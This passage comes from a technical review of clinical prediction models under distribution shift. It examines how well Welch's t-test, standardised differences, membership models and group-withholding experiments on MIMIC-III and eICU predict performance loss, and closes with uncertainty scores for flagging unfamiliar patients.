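| First half | 60 beats, 90 mmHg | 60 beats, 150 mmHg |
| Second half | 120 beats, 150 mmHg | 120 beats, 90 mmHg |

Both groups have an average heart rate of 90 and an average blood pressure of 120, with the same standard deviations. Welch's t is zero for both features, so the share of differing features is 0%. But in group A the two measurements rise together (a correlation of +1), and in group B one rises as the other falls (a correlation of −1).

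The difference matters clinically because a racing heart with low blood pressure is a classic sign of shock, and only group B contains such patients. A model trained on group A could not learn to recognise this pattern, because heart rate minus blood pressure is −30 for every patient in that group.

Austin found a similar problem in simulated studies of a treatment that had no effect. The outcome depended on two characteristics and on their product. Austin matched treated with untreated patients using a model that left out the product. The matched groups looked alike on both characteristics, with average differences of 0.04 standard deviations, but differed by 0.45 on the product. The treatment appeared to change the outcome by 0.35, compared with 0.02 when the matching model included the product.

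Welch's t-test compares only the average of each feature, but Ulmer and colleagues' features partly make up for this because they include each patient's minimum, maximum and standard deviation over time. The test can therefore show that one group's blood pressure fluctuates more during a stay. However, none of the features combines heart rate with blood pressure.

### Swapping the groups gives the same answer

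Swapping the two groups changes the sign of t but not the p-value, so the number of features on which men and women differ is the same whichever group comes first. Welch's test therefore can't show whether it is riskier to train a model on men and use it to treat women, or the reverse.

The risk often depends on which group the model was trained on. Training data from a wide mix of patients probably includes some like those in a narrow group, but data from the narrow group leaves out most of the mix. In MIMIC-III, the models predicted death less well than usual when Ulmer and colleagues withheld emergency patients from training, but not when they withheld elective patients, even though the elective group had the higher share of differing features.

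The elective and emergency groups should have had identical shares of differing features, because together they make up the whole MIMIC-III cohort. Ulmer and colleagues report 379 differing features for elective patients and 349 for emergency patients, and 185 for women and 176 for men, but don't explain the gaps. They may have compared all of a group's patients with only the training portion of the others. That would make the test slightly more sensitive when the smaller group is withheld, and the smaller group has the higher count in both pairs. In eICU, the count is 292 for both sexes.

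### Missing values and repeated stays

Hospital records have many gaps, and Ulmer and colleagues filled each one with the feature's average, which makes a group look more like everyone else. If equal proportions of both groups lack a reading, this has little effect on the test because the difference in means and its standard error shrink by about the same factor. The test loses power when the proportions differ. For two groups of equal size, with readings for 90% of one and 10% of the other, filling the gaps cuts t to about 60% of its value from the recorded readings alone.

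In the extreme case, staff never record a variable for one group. The standard Glasgow coma scale scores speech and obedience to commands, so it makes little sense for a newborn. If the newborns had no Glasgow scores and received the adults' average instead, the test would find no difference in 140 features (all the Glasgow features except the counts). It could then find a difference in at most 76% of the features for newborns, which may partly explain why their share stops at 70%.

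Welch's test also assumes independent observations, but the MIMIC-III cohort has 21,139 stays from 18,094 patients, and stays by the same person tend to resemble each other. If no patient had more than two stays and readings from the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 7% too small, and a test meant to have a 1% false positive rate would have a rate of 1.6%. The eICU cohort avoids this problem by including one stay per patient.

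The problem is much worse in data with one row per day. The Amsterdam dataset that Zadorozhny and colleagues used has about 3.7 rows per patient. With the same correlation of 0.5 and the same number of rows for every patient, the false positive rate would be about 9%. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping one row per patient or averaging each patient's rows before testing.

### Measuring the size of a difference

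The simplest replacement for the p-value is the standardised mean difference, which divides the difference between the means by a typical standard deviation instead of by the standard error:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

In the heart-rate example, d = 2.9/23.7 = 0.12, and it would still be 0.12 with a hundred times as many patients. Some researchers treat 0.1 as the threshold for a meaningful difference, although Austin notes that there is no consensus. For two normal distributions with equal variance, a d of 0.1 means that 7.7% of their combined area does not overlap.

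In Austin's comparison of two groups of heart attack patients, the number of characteristics that differ depends heavily on the measure. Of 24 characteristics, 15 (63%) differ at p < 0.01, but only eight (33%) have a standardised difference above 0.1. Potassium is one of the seven that meet only the first threshold. Its p-value is 0.006, but the two groups' averages are the same to one decimal place and the standardised difference is 0.061.

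Medical researchers still use significance tests for this purpose. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 medical papers that used propensity scores, a method of making treated and untreated patients comparable. About a fifth reported no check that the groups were alike, and the most common check among the rest was a significance test. According to the review, such tests are flawed because they depend on sample size and because they concern a wider population when only the patients in the study matter. The problem of sample size applies fully to stress tests, but the problem of the wider population doesn't, because a stress test is meant to inform a hospital about future patients.

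The standardised difference also has weaknesses. It is noisy in small groups. For the 317 eICU patients with complicated hypertension, chance alone could easily produce a value of 0.11. Filling in missing readings with the average also shrinks it. If three-quarters of the readings are missing in both groups, a true difference of 0.20 becomes 0.10. Finally, a fixed threshold doesn't account for how much a feature matters to the prediction. A difference of 0.1 in a strong predictor of death matters more than a difference of 0.3 in a feature the model barely uses. *Tuning LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting* warns, based on simulations, that values well below 0.1 don't by themselves show that two groups are similar enough.

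### Comparing whole distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, meaning the proportions of patients at or below each value. It can detect differences in spread or shape even when the means are equal. If heart rate is normally distributed with the same mean in both groups but a standard deviation of 10 in one and 20 in the other, Welch's t will be near zero, but the largest gap will be 0.16. For a categorical feature, such as ward type, researchers can use a chi-squared test, which compares the number of patients in each category with the number expected if the groups were alike. If 40 of 100 patients in one group have diabetes and 20 of 100 in the other, the expected number is 30 in each. The statistic is 9.5, which is above the threshold of 6.6 for significance at p < 0.01.

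De Winter favours testing whole distributions in this way, because groups with different means usually differ in variance and skewness too. But both tests are significance tests, so they have the same problem with sample size. For the sexes in MIMIC-III, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would flag a gap as small as 0.027 between the cumulative distributions. It also cannot separate groups A and B above, because each feature on its own has the same distribution in both groups.

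Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve the sample-size problem either. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature would need p < 0.01/588, or 0.000017. That raises the smallest significant difference between the sexes in MIMIC-III from 0.043 to 0.071 standard deviations, which is still trivial. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false positives among the features declared different. With a limit of 5%, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most (k/588) × 0.05, and declares every feature up to that rank different. At rank 185 the cutoff is 0.016. All 185 features that differed for women had p-values below 0.01, so the procedure would keep every one. Both corrections protect against false positives, but the share of features that differ significantly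 is misleading because it includes real differences that are too small to matter.

### Comparing all features at once

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to detect that new data differ from the training data. One was maximum mean discrepancy, which scores how similar each pair of patients is and then computes

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

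The similarity of two patients is exp(−distance²/σ), which is 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between patients. If both measurements in groups A and B are rescaled to +1 and −1, the median distance is 2. The average similarity is then 0.51 within each group and 0.14 between them. This makes MMD² about 0.75, so it detects the difference that every one-feature test missed. To get a p-value, researchers shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the result is at least as large.

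This method takes a lot of computation because it compares pairs of examples, and the MIMIC-III training set contains about 109 million pairs of stays. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on at most 1,000 new examples, and they note that its power falls as the number of features grows. It also doesn't identify which features differ.

Another option is to train a classifier to predict which group each patient belongs to. Rabanser and colleagues trained one on half of the data and tested it on the other half. If it does better than chance on the second half, the groups differ. They also used the classifier to look for harmful differences. They suggest obtaining the true labels for the new examples it classifies with the most confidence, then checking whether the prediction model gets them right. This helps to separate harmless differences from damaging ones, although a hospital may have to wait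 for the outcomes.

The classifier's AUROC, which here measures how well it tells the groups apart, is a better summary than a p-value because it doesn't automatically rise with sample size. A single normally distributed feature that differs by 0.04 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.51. Small differences can add up, which is the best argument for counting them. If all 588 features were independent and differed by 0.038 standard deviations, a classifier that combined them would have an AUROC of 0.74. But the features overlap heavily, and if they carried only as much information as 14 independent features, the AUROC would be 0.54.

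### Membership models and predicted risks

Medical statisticians use the same kind of classifier, which *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) calls a membership model. It is a logistic regression that uses inputs including the predictors and the outcome to estimate whether a patient comes from the data used to develop a prediction model or from the new data used to test it. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the two samples are alike, so good performance on the new sample shows only that the model's results are reproducible. A higher AUROC means that the samples differ more, so the new sample is a harder test of whether the model works elsewhere. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* applies this method to models of sick leave.

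Debray and colleagues tried it on a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. They developed the model on 1,295 patients and tested it on three other samples. The last column below shows the correction to the log-odds of the predicted risks needed to match the outcomes. Zero is ideal, and a negative number means the predicted risks were too high.

| Sample | Patients | Membership AUROC | Prediction AUROC | Correction needed |
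|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,295 | – | 0.79 | 0 |
| Validation 1 | 791 | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| Validation 2 | 1,028 | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Validation 3 | 1,756 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The model ranked patients better in the two samples that differed most from the development data than in the development data itself. Overall calibration did not improve with similarity either. The model needed almost no correction in the least similar sample but a large correction in the most similar one, because only 16% of that sample's patients had a clot, compared with 22% in the development data. Three samples and one model can't establish a general rule, but they show that predictions don't always get worse when patients differ greatly from those in the development data.

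Debray and colleagues explain the better ranking with a second measure, the spread of the model's predicted risks (on the log-odds scale). The less similar samples had a wider spread, and patients whose risks are far apart are easier to rank than patients who are all at moderate risk. Unlike Welch's test, this measure suggests whether ranking will improve (a wider spread in the new group) or get worse (a narrower one). It also depends only on features the model uses. In a compatible result, Rabanser and colleagues found that comparing a trained model's outputs was the best way to detect a shift in images.

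With 588 features and only 675 epilepsy patients, a logistic regression membership model could separate the groups by fitting chance patterns, so researchers should measure its AUROC on patients it was not trained on. Logistic regression would also have an AUROC of 0.5 on groups A and B, because neither feature is informative without the other. To separate these groups, researchers could add the product of the two features to the regression or use a more flexible classifier, such as a set of decision trees.

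All these methods measure how much patients differ, but in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue for testing harm directly. Their method looks for any subgroup in which the model's errors increase by more than a set amount. An expert must choose that amount and a minimum subgroup size in advance, because staff who receive alarms about negligible changes learn to ignore them. Ulmer and colleagues' check had no such minimum. Singh and Xia's method requires outcomes for patients from both populations, whereas Welch's test needs only their features.

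## Experiments that withhold a patient group from training

Ulmer and colleagues took the groups they had compared by Welch's t-test, left each one out of the training data, and measured how well the models predicted death for that group. Their results help check whether the share of features that differ predicts a loss of performance.

### Eleven groups in MIMIC-III

Because the models used the first 48 hours of intensive care, Ulmer and colleagues kept only adults who stayed at least that long, and left out admissions with several intensive-care transfers. That gave them 21,139 stays in MIMIC-III and 38,072 in eICU, where 12.5% ended in death. They trained eight types of model on each dataset:

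- logistic regression
- a small neural network
- the same kind of network with its outputs rescaled to improve calibration
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and makes several predictions for each patient
- Bayes by Backprop, which learns a probability distribution for each weight in the network instead of a single value
- an ensemble of separately trained networks
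- a bootstrapped ensemble, whose members learn from different resamples of the patients
- an anchored ensemble, which pulls each member towards a different random set of weights so that the members disagree more

All results are averages over five training runs. On ordinary test patients, seven of the eight models had a prediction AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85 in both datasets. The eighth, Bayes by Backprop, had 0.63 in MIMIC-III and 0.61 in eICU. Its scores on the withheld MIMIC-III groups range from 0.36 to 0.69 and are best ignored, because it predicted poorly even on ordinary test patients.

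The table gives the anchored ensemble's results in MIMIC-III, where it scored 0.84 on ordinary patients. Group sizes are relative to the full dataset, which did not include the newborns.

| Withheld group | Size | Share of differing features | Prediction AUROC | Change from ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 14.6% | 70% | 0.47 | −0.37 |
| Elective admissions | 13.4% | 64% | 0.86 | +0.02 |
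| Emergency or urgent admissions | 86.6% | 59% | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| Acute or unspecified renal failure | 20.2% | 57% | 0.77 | −0.07 |
| Hypertension with complications | 10.8% | 51% | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| Black patients | 9.5% | 51% | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Epilepsy, convulsions | 4.6% | 40% | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Thyroid disorders | 8.2% | 39% | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| White patients | 71.2% | 33% | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| Women | 45.0% | 31% | 0.82 | −0.02 |
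| Men | 55.0% | 30% | 0.83 | −0.01 |

The other six working models had similar results. They scored 0.72 to 0.75 on emergency admissions and 0.86 to 0.88 on elective ones. On newborns they did even worse than the anchored ensemble, at 0.34 to 0.38, so they usually gave a higher risk to a newborn who survived than to one who died.

A score that far below chance suggests that the models had learned a relationship that holds in adults but is reversed in newborns. Heart rate is a plausible explanation, since a fall to 90 beats a minute is dangerous in a newborn but would lower the risk predicted by a model trained on adults.

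### The share of differing features and the loss of performance

Across the eleven groups, the correlation between the share of differing features and the anchored ensemble's AUROC is −0.57, but it weakens to −0.25 without the newborns. With only ten groups left, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.76 to 0.45. Even that range is too narrow because it treats the groups as independent, when the men are everyone who is not in the group of women.

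The elective patients show that a high share doesn't guarantee a loss, but no group with a share below 50% lost more than 0.04.

The link looks much stronger in eICU. The network with rescaled outputs scored 0.84 on ordinary patients and 0.79 on both elective admissions (81% of features differ) and renal failure (75%), but 0.85 on thyroid disorders and 0.91 on complicated hypertension (both 39%). Across all ten eICU groups, the correlation between the share of features that differ and the score is −0.82. That share might therefore be a useful warning, at least within one dataset.

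Withholding patients with hypertension can't have made the model better at predicting their deaths, so the AUROC of 0.91 must reflect chance or the fact that some groups are easier to predict for than others. If differences in difficulty between groups can raise the AUROC by 0.07, they can presumably lower it by as much, and most of the losses in both datasets are no larger than that. The correlation may show only that patients with many unusual features are harder to rank, whichever patients the model was trained on.

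Elective admissions are another example. They were among the easiest patients to predict in MIMIC-III and among the hardest in eICU, even though they made up a large share of patients in both.

### Difficult patients or unfamiliar ones

A model may score lower on a withheld group because the patients are unfamiliar, because predictions for them are difficult even when similar patients are in the training data, or because withholding them left less data to train on. Ulmer and colleagues compared each group with the general population, which cannot distinguish these causes. They do not report results for a model trained with such patients included, which would show how difficult the group is, or for one trained on a random sample the same size as the reduced training set, which would show the effect of having less data.

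For emergency admissions, some arithmetic can stand in for the missing comparison on difficulty. Emergency patients account for 2,708 of the 2,805 deaths in the cohort and 15,591 of the 18,334 survivors, so in 82% of the pairs that AUROC compares, both patients were emergencies. Suppose an ordinary model, trained on everyone, put every one of the other pairs in the right order. To reach its overall AUROC of 0.847, it would still need to score

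(0.847 − 0.179) / 0.821 = 0.81

on the emergency pairs. If it made any mistakes elsewhere, it would need to score higher. An ordinary model must therefore score at least 0.81 on emergency patients, and the standard network trained without them scored 0.74. Their own difficulty explains at most 0.03 of the drop of 0.11. The remaining 0.07 or more comes from withholding them, through some mixture of unfamiliarity and lost data.

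This method works only for very large groups. Pairs within the renal failure group make up about 6% of all pairs, so the overall AUROC puts almost no limit on the AUROC an ordinary model would have within the group.

The elective training set was so small that the loss of training data is a serious alternative explanation for the emergency result. Ulmer and colleagues also tuned the models' settings only once per dataset, so the models trained on elective patients apparently used settings chosen for a far larger training set.

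### Moving models between hospitals

Ulmer and colleagues also trained models on all of MIMIC-III and tested them on eICU, and vice versa. The standard network scored 0.87 in both directions, and logistic regression scored 0.84 on MIMIC-III and 0.86 on eICU. The features of the two datasets hardly overlap, so this would have been one of the hardest tests in the study if distance predicted failure.

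These figures are puzzlingly high. The standard network had scored 0.85 and 0.84 on new patients from its own dataset. The anchored ensemble trained on eICU reached 0.91 on the Boston patients, compared with 0.84 for the ensemble trained in Boston. eICU's larger size could explain that difference, but not why the models from Boston also beat the local ones in eICU. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that prediction generalises well across the two datasets, but they don't discuss the improvement.

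In a newer study, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) found a clear drop in performance at hospitals left out of training. Pike also predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, training on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients and testing on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and 43,878 eICU patients at 204 others. With features that summarised how each patient's readings changed over time, AUROC was 0.87 for the later patients at the same hospital and 0.82 in eICU. Some of the gap could arise because eICU patients are harder to rank by risk. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the models that Ulmer and colleagues trained and tested within eICU did about as well as those they trained and tested within MIMIC-III.

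Pike then added features that describe when and how often staff took measurements. These raised AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 on the later Boston patients but made no clear difference in eICU (0.819 without them, 0.818 with them). When every eICU hospital counted equally, the extra features made predictions slightly worse. How often a nurse checks a patient's blood pressure depends partly on how ill the patient is and partly on the hospital's routine, and a model trained in one hospital cannot separate the two.

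When Pike trained on eICU instead, the measurement features did help, both in eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston. They still helped after Pike cut the training data to match the original Boston set in size (7,762 patients) and death rate. Without this control, the larger eICU training set would have been the obvious explanation. Pike suggests that variety in the training hospitals may matter more than the number of patients.

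Two models can also rank patients about equally well overall and still disagree about individuals, which an AUROC for the whole population would not reveal. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) followed patients hour by hour and compared scores from models trained on MIMIC-IV and models trained at Emory. For a typical patient, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54 in MIMIC-IV and 0.59 at Emory, compared with 0.92 and 0.90 for models from the same institution. For about one patient in seven or eight, the correlation was negative, so one set of models tended to show the patient improving while the other showed decline.

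### BEDS-Bench: the same patients, different training data

Avati and colleagues included both of the missing controls in their benchmark. They divided patients into non-overlapping groups, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on every group. Each group can therefore be scored with and without similar patients in the training data. They also cut the training sets in each comparison to the size of the smallest one, though they matched them only by number of patients.

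They divided the patients in three ways:

- **By population:** 36,909 adults and 7,651 newborns from MIMIC-III, and 12,293 patients from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China, whose ages range from birth to 18
- **By sex:** the men and women in MIMIC-III
- **By age:** five bands of MIMIC-III adults, from 15–50 to over 80

The models used data from the first 24 hours of an admission to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, stay at least three more days, or stay at least seven more days. The seven algorithms included logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), ordinary neural networks and several methods designed to give better estimates of uncertainty.

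The next table shows prediction AUROC for death in hospital. Each cell has the median of the seven algorithms, followed by the range.

| Trained on | Tested on adults | Tested on newborns | Tested on Chinese children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.71 (0.65–0.78) | 0.84 (0.12–0.95) | 0.53 (0.31–0.69) |
| Newborns | 0.53 (0.38–0.59) | 0.79 (0.76–0.97) | 0.58 (0.40–0.62) |
| Chinese children | 0.49 (0.43–0.50) | 0.89 (0.54–0.95) | 0.80 (0.75–0.83) |

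In the column for the Chinese children, models trained on such children scored about 0.80, while models trained on the same number of American adults scored close to chance. This loss can't be due to the size of the training sets or to the children being intrinsically hard to predict for. But the two groups differ in much more than age. The hospitals are in different countries, and Avati and colleagues had to translate diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests between two coding systems.

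Most models trained on adults predicted newborn deaths well, and adult-trained logistic regression (0.94) even beat the version trained on newborns (0.79). One reason may be that the newborn training set contained far fewer deaths. Only 0.5% of the newborns died, so a training set of about 6,100 newborns contained around 30 deaths, while the same number of adults contained around 800.

The result also seems to contradict that of Ulmer and colleagues, whose adult-trained logistic regression scored 0.38 on newborns from the same hospital. Differences in the inputs may explain this. Ulmer and colleagues used statistics such as the average heart rate, which mean different things at different ages. For most of their models, Avati and colleagues used mainly indicators of whether each code appeared in the record. A very sick patient of any age tends to have more tests, drugs and diagnoses recorded,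 so a pattern learned from adults could still work for newborns.

The test set contained only about eight newborn deaths, so the results for them are weak evidence in either direction. With so few deaths, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.09. The spread between algorithms is too wide to be sampling error alone, especially since all of them were tested on the same patients.

Length of stay gives much firmer evidence about newborns, because 55% of them stayed at least three more days. Models trained on newborns scored 0.84 to 0.91 on this task, while models trained on adults scored 0.20 to 0.58, including 0.51 for logistic regression, which had predicted newborn deaths well. Neither small numbers nor the difficulty of the task can explain the clear failure of the models trained on adults. Whether a model performs well on newborns therefore depends on both what it predicts and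 how it works.

### Sex, age and calibration in BEDS-Bench

Training on men rather than women, or the reverse, made little difference. With every algorithm Avati and colleagues used, models trained on men predicted women's deaths within 0.02 of models trained on women, and the same was true in reverse. This is the cleanest result in the benchmark because both groups come from one hospital, have nearly the same death rate and supplied equal training sets. Ulmer and colleagues found that about 30% of features differ between the sexes, so a difference of that size can occur with almost no loss in performance.

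Age had a larger effect. When Avati and colleagues trained on patients aged 15 to 50, the median AUROC for death fell from 0.77 on new patients in the same age range to 0.61 on those over 80. Deaths may be harder to predict in old age, and without results from models trained on the oldest band, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from the lack of older patients in training. In the 2026 prognosis study discussed earlier, the decline between patients under 40 and those aged 85 and over was only 0.06. If that is roughly typical, the lack of older patients in training could account for much of the 0.16 fall.

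Calibration also generally got worse with age. For models trained on the youngest band, the expected calibration error was 0.12 to 0.15 on patients of the same age and 0.23 to 0.32 on those over 80. The error barely changed between the sexes. Avati and colleagues conclude that every model remained poorly calibrated on unfamiliar patients, except when the test patients were newborns.

That conclusion needs some care because the models were also badly calibrated on the kind of patients they were trained on. Adult-trained models had a calibration error of 0.18 to 0.22 on adults, 13.3% of whom died. Giving every adult a 13.3% risk would have produced an error close to zero.

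A useless model can also have a low calibration error. The neural network trained on newborns had an error of 0.127 on adults, better than the 0.175 of the same network trained on adults. But the newborn-trained network's AUROC on adults was 0.44, worse than chance. A model that predicted that no adult would die would have an error of 0.133, and this network's predictions were probably close to that. Similarly, the good calibration on newborns may mean little more than that the models gave most of them a low risk.

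### Choosing hospitals by the model's own failures

People chose all the groups so far by judging which patients might be different. Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, tried to identify them from the model's performance instead. They reasoned that a model depends on combinations of features that no simple rule about age or diagnosis would capture, so a loss of performance could be a better sign of unfamiliar patients than any single characteristic.

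They worked with 29,082 eICU patients from 127 hospitals and again predicted death from the first 48 hours. The procedure has four steps:

1. Leave out one hospital and train a model on all the others.
2. Calculate the model's AUROC on new patients from the training hospitals, and subtract its AUROC on the hospital left out.
3. Repeat this for every hospital and rank the hospitals by the difference.
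4. Treat the worst fifth as candidate OOD hospitals, using the largest of them for testing and the others to decide when to stop training.

Spathis and Hyland then checked whether the twelve test hospitals were unfamiliar. They compared three models: one trained without any of the candidate hospitals, one trained only on the test hospitals, and one trained on every hospital. If the test hospitals' patients were unfamiliar, the two models trained on those hospitals should have done better than the first.

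Training on the withheld hospitals didn't improve predictions for their patients. The AUROCs were 0.71 when training left those hospitals out, 0.71 when it used only them and 0.72 when it used all the data. When Spathis and Hyland cut all three training sets to about 1,500 patients, the AUROCs were 0.68, 0.67 and 0.69. The models scored far lower on these hospitals than the 0.84 to 0.88 they had reached on patients from their training hospitals.

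The 95% intervals were about 0.16 wide, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the most likely explanation is that the procedure picked hospitals where prediction was difficult or where performance was low by chance. Nearly all the candidate hospitals had between 100 and 400 patients. In a hospital with 100 patients, of whom 11 died, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.07. If all 127 hospitals were that size and prediction were equally easy in each, the worst fifth would still appear about 0.10 worse than average. Spathis and Hyland recognise that the ranking is unstable and suggest comparing it with a simulation in which every hospital has the same expected performance.

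They also tested groups defined by age and sex. A model trained only on the oldest patients did worse on that group than a model trained on everyone else. On young women, the model trained on that group scored 0.82 and the one trained without it scored 0.81, a difference too small to show which model is better.

In their experiment, cutting the training set from 17,962 patients to 1,554 lowered AUROC from 0.71 to 0.68. If losing data had a similar effect in Ulmer and colleagues' experiment, it would account for roughly 0.03 of the drop in AUROC for emergency patients, and unfamiliarity would have to explain 0.04 or more. This is only a rough guess, because the intervals are wide and the models differ. The true effect of losing data could be larger, because the elective training set also had fewer deaths than the one Spathis and Hyland cut down.

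Researchers can instead choose which hospitals to withhold by outcome. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) ranks eICU hospitals by how far their average length of stay differs from the overall average. This makes the test demanding, so the paper warns that its results don't estimate how well a model would perform across eICU hospitals in general.

### Training methods meant to generalise

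Domain generalisation methods train on data from several settings, such as different hospitals, to find patterns that hold in all of them, in the hope that these patterns will also hold in new settings. Spathis and Hyland describe discouraging results from other researchers' tests of these methods, but did not test them themselves. Haoran Zhang and colleagues withheld hospitals in the American South and found that ordinary training without them did as well as training that included them, so there was no lost performance for a better method to recover. When they then created artificial shifts, such as added noise, the domain generalisation methods still had no significant advantage. Lin Lawrence Guo and colleagues tested models on later years of MIMIC data. The methods again had difficulty outperforming ordinary training, and time had a significant effect on only one of the four tasks, predicting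 sepsis.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, included only tasks on which strong standard models did significantly worse on the withheld group, so that each task had a loss to repair. Their 15 tasks cover health, finance and education. Among the medical tasks, accuracy in predicting intensive-care deaths fell by 6.3 percentage points when they withheld patients with certain types of insurance. It fell by 5.9 points for readmission of diabetic patients when they withheld some sources of admission, and by 4.5 points for diabetes diagnosis when they withheld racial groups.

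None of the 19 methods tested consistently beat standard models based on decision trees. The methods designed for robustness tended to narrow the performance gap between groups included in training and groups withheld from it by doing worse on the included groups, which would not benefit a hospital. A small gap is a poor goal in itself, because a model that guesses at random has no gap.

Gardner and colleagues also looked for what predicts the gap. Across tasks and models, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in how common the outcome was, but no clear relation with the change in the features or in how features relate to outcomes. Part of this pattern comes from using accuracy as the measure, so it is weaker evidence against using differences in features to predict failure than it appears. If 10% of patients die in the training group and 16% in the withheld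 group, a model that always predicts survival falls from 90% to 84% accuracy, but it is no worse at telling patients apart, with an AUROC of 0.5 in both groups. The pattern may also be weaker for clinical predictions, because the four tasks with the largest changes in outcome frequency concerned loans, schoolwork, colleges and insurance coverage.

In an exploratory analysis, Gardner and colleagues found that the change in features had a correlation of 0.99 with the change in the models' predictions. Together with the lack of a clear link to accuracy, this suggests that unusual features reliably lead to different predictions that may or may not be wrong. Different predictions can be correct if, for example, the group is sicker and should therefore receive higher predicted risks.

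### From adults to children in recent models

Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They might cope better with unfamiliar patients because they have learned from so many. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) adapted six foundation models and two older image networks using only adults' chest X-rays, then tested how well each identified findings such as pneumonia and tuberculosis in children's X-rays.

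All eight models scored more than 10 points of AUROC lower on children than on adults. The best fell from about 0.92 to 0.79. A good score on adults did not guarantee a good score on children. For example, when Inácio and colleagues trained only the final layer of BioViL-T, a medical model, it scored 0.81 on adults but 0.39 on children. Retraining the whole network on adults raised its score on children to 0.68. Full retraining reduced the average loss across the eight models from 22 points to 17, although some models did better on children when most of the network stayed fixed.

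The images of adults and children came mainly from different datasets, and Inácio and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of age from that of differences in how the images were made. The labels also differ, because three radiologists examined each adult training image but only one examined each child's. The study doesn't include a model trained on the children's images, which would have shown what score was achievable.

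*Self-supervised machine learning using adult inpatient data produces effective models* (Lemmon, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used health records to compare models trained on adults with models trained on children, testing both on the same children. The adult model was self-supervised, meaning it first learned patterns in the records without using any outcome data. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management*, the adult model reached an average AUROC of 0.90 across several outcomes in children, while logistic regression trained on children reached 0.87.

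So a model that learned from adults can match a simple model that learned from children. The comparison doesn't show whether training on adults lowered performance, because Lemmon and colleagues changed the type of model along with the training patients. The same self-supervised method trained on children might have scored higher. The review also describes the adult model as fine-tuned to predict the children's outcomes. If so, the test did not fully withhold children from training.

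Some evidence also supports transfer in the opposite direction, from children to adults. In *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings*, Devadiga, Singh and colleagues used vital signs from 984 stays in a children's intensive care unit in New Delhi to train a model to fill in hidden readings from the others. The model also worked on adults in MIMIC-III and eICU without retraining. However, filling in a missing heart rate transfers more easily than judging whether a patient is in danger, because it depends mostly on the readings just before and after. When Devadiga and colleagues predicted shock in children, they had to use a definition that varied with age. The ratio of heart rate to blood pressure had to be above 2.3 to count as shock in the youngest infants, but only above 0.77 in children over 12.

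Developers of the newest health-record models have mostly responded to the gap by adding children to the training data. *TEDDY* (2026) notes that almost every generative model of health records was trained on adults or mixed ages, and trains a separate model on 1.6 million patients of Texas Children's Hospital. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Mankowski and Ramsis (2026) take a model that simulates a patient's future record, extend it to a broader population, and test its disease predictions in patients aged 2 to 17. They call for further checks on subgroups and in new settings.

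Including a patient group in the training data is probably better for those patients than hoping the model will generalise to them. It also makes a withheld-group experiment much harder to run, because someone would have to retrain the model without that group. For a model built on a vast private collection of records, few people outside the company that developed it have the data or computing power to do that.

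## Whether models recognise unfamiliar patients

A poor prediction does less harm if it comes with a warning that the patient is unlike the model's training data, because the doctor can then disregard the predicted risk and rely on clinical judgement.

To produce such a warning, developers need a score that tends to be higher for unfamiliar patients, and a threshold above which the software flags the patient. Researchers usually report detection AUROC, which covers every threshold, but a hospital has to pick one. Suppose it is willing to have 5% of ordinary patients flagged. If the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar patients follow normal distributions with the same variance, the software will catch these shares of the unfamiliar patients:

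| Detection AUROC | Unfamiliar patients flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 6% |
| 0.61 | 11% |
| 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.98 | 90% |

Even at 0.90, most flags would be false alarms if unfamiliar patients were rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients were unfamiliar, the software would flag 57 of those 100 and 495 ordinary patients.

### Scores based on the predicted risk

The simplest uncertainty score is 1 minus the maximum class probability, which is the highest probability the model assigns to any outcome. If a model predicts that a patient has a 13% risk of dying in hospital, the maximum class probability is the 0.87 probability of survival, so the uncertainty is 0.13.

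Predictive entropy is a similar measure:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when the predicted risk is 50%, and falls to 0 when the risk is 0% or 100%. A risk of 13% gives an entropy of 0.56. With one model and two outcomes, entropy and maximum class probability rank patients in the same order of uncertainty, so their detection AUROCs are identical.

Both scores measure only how close the predicted risk is to 50%. A very sick patient with a predicted risk of 40% has an entropy of 0.97, even if the training data contain hundreds of similar patients. An unfamiliar patient with a predicted risk of 1% has an entropy of 0.08.

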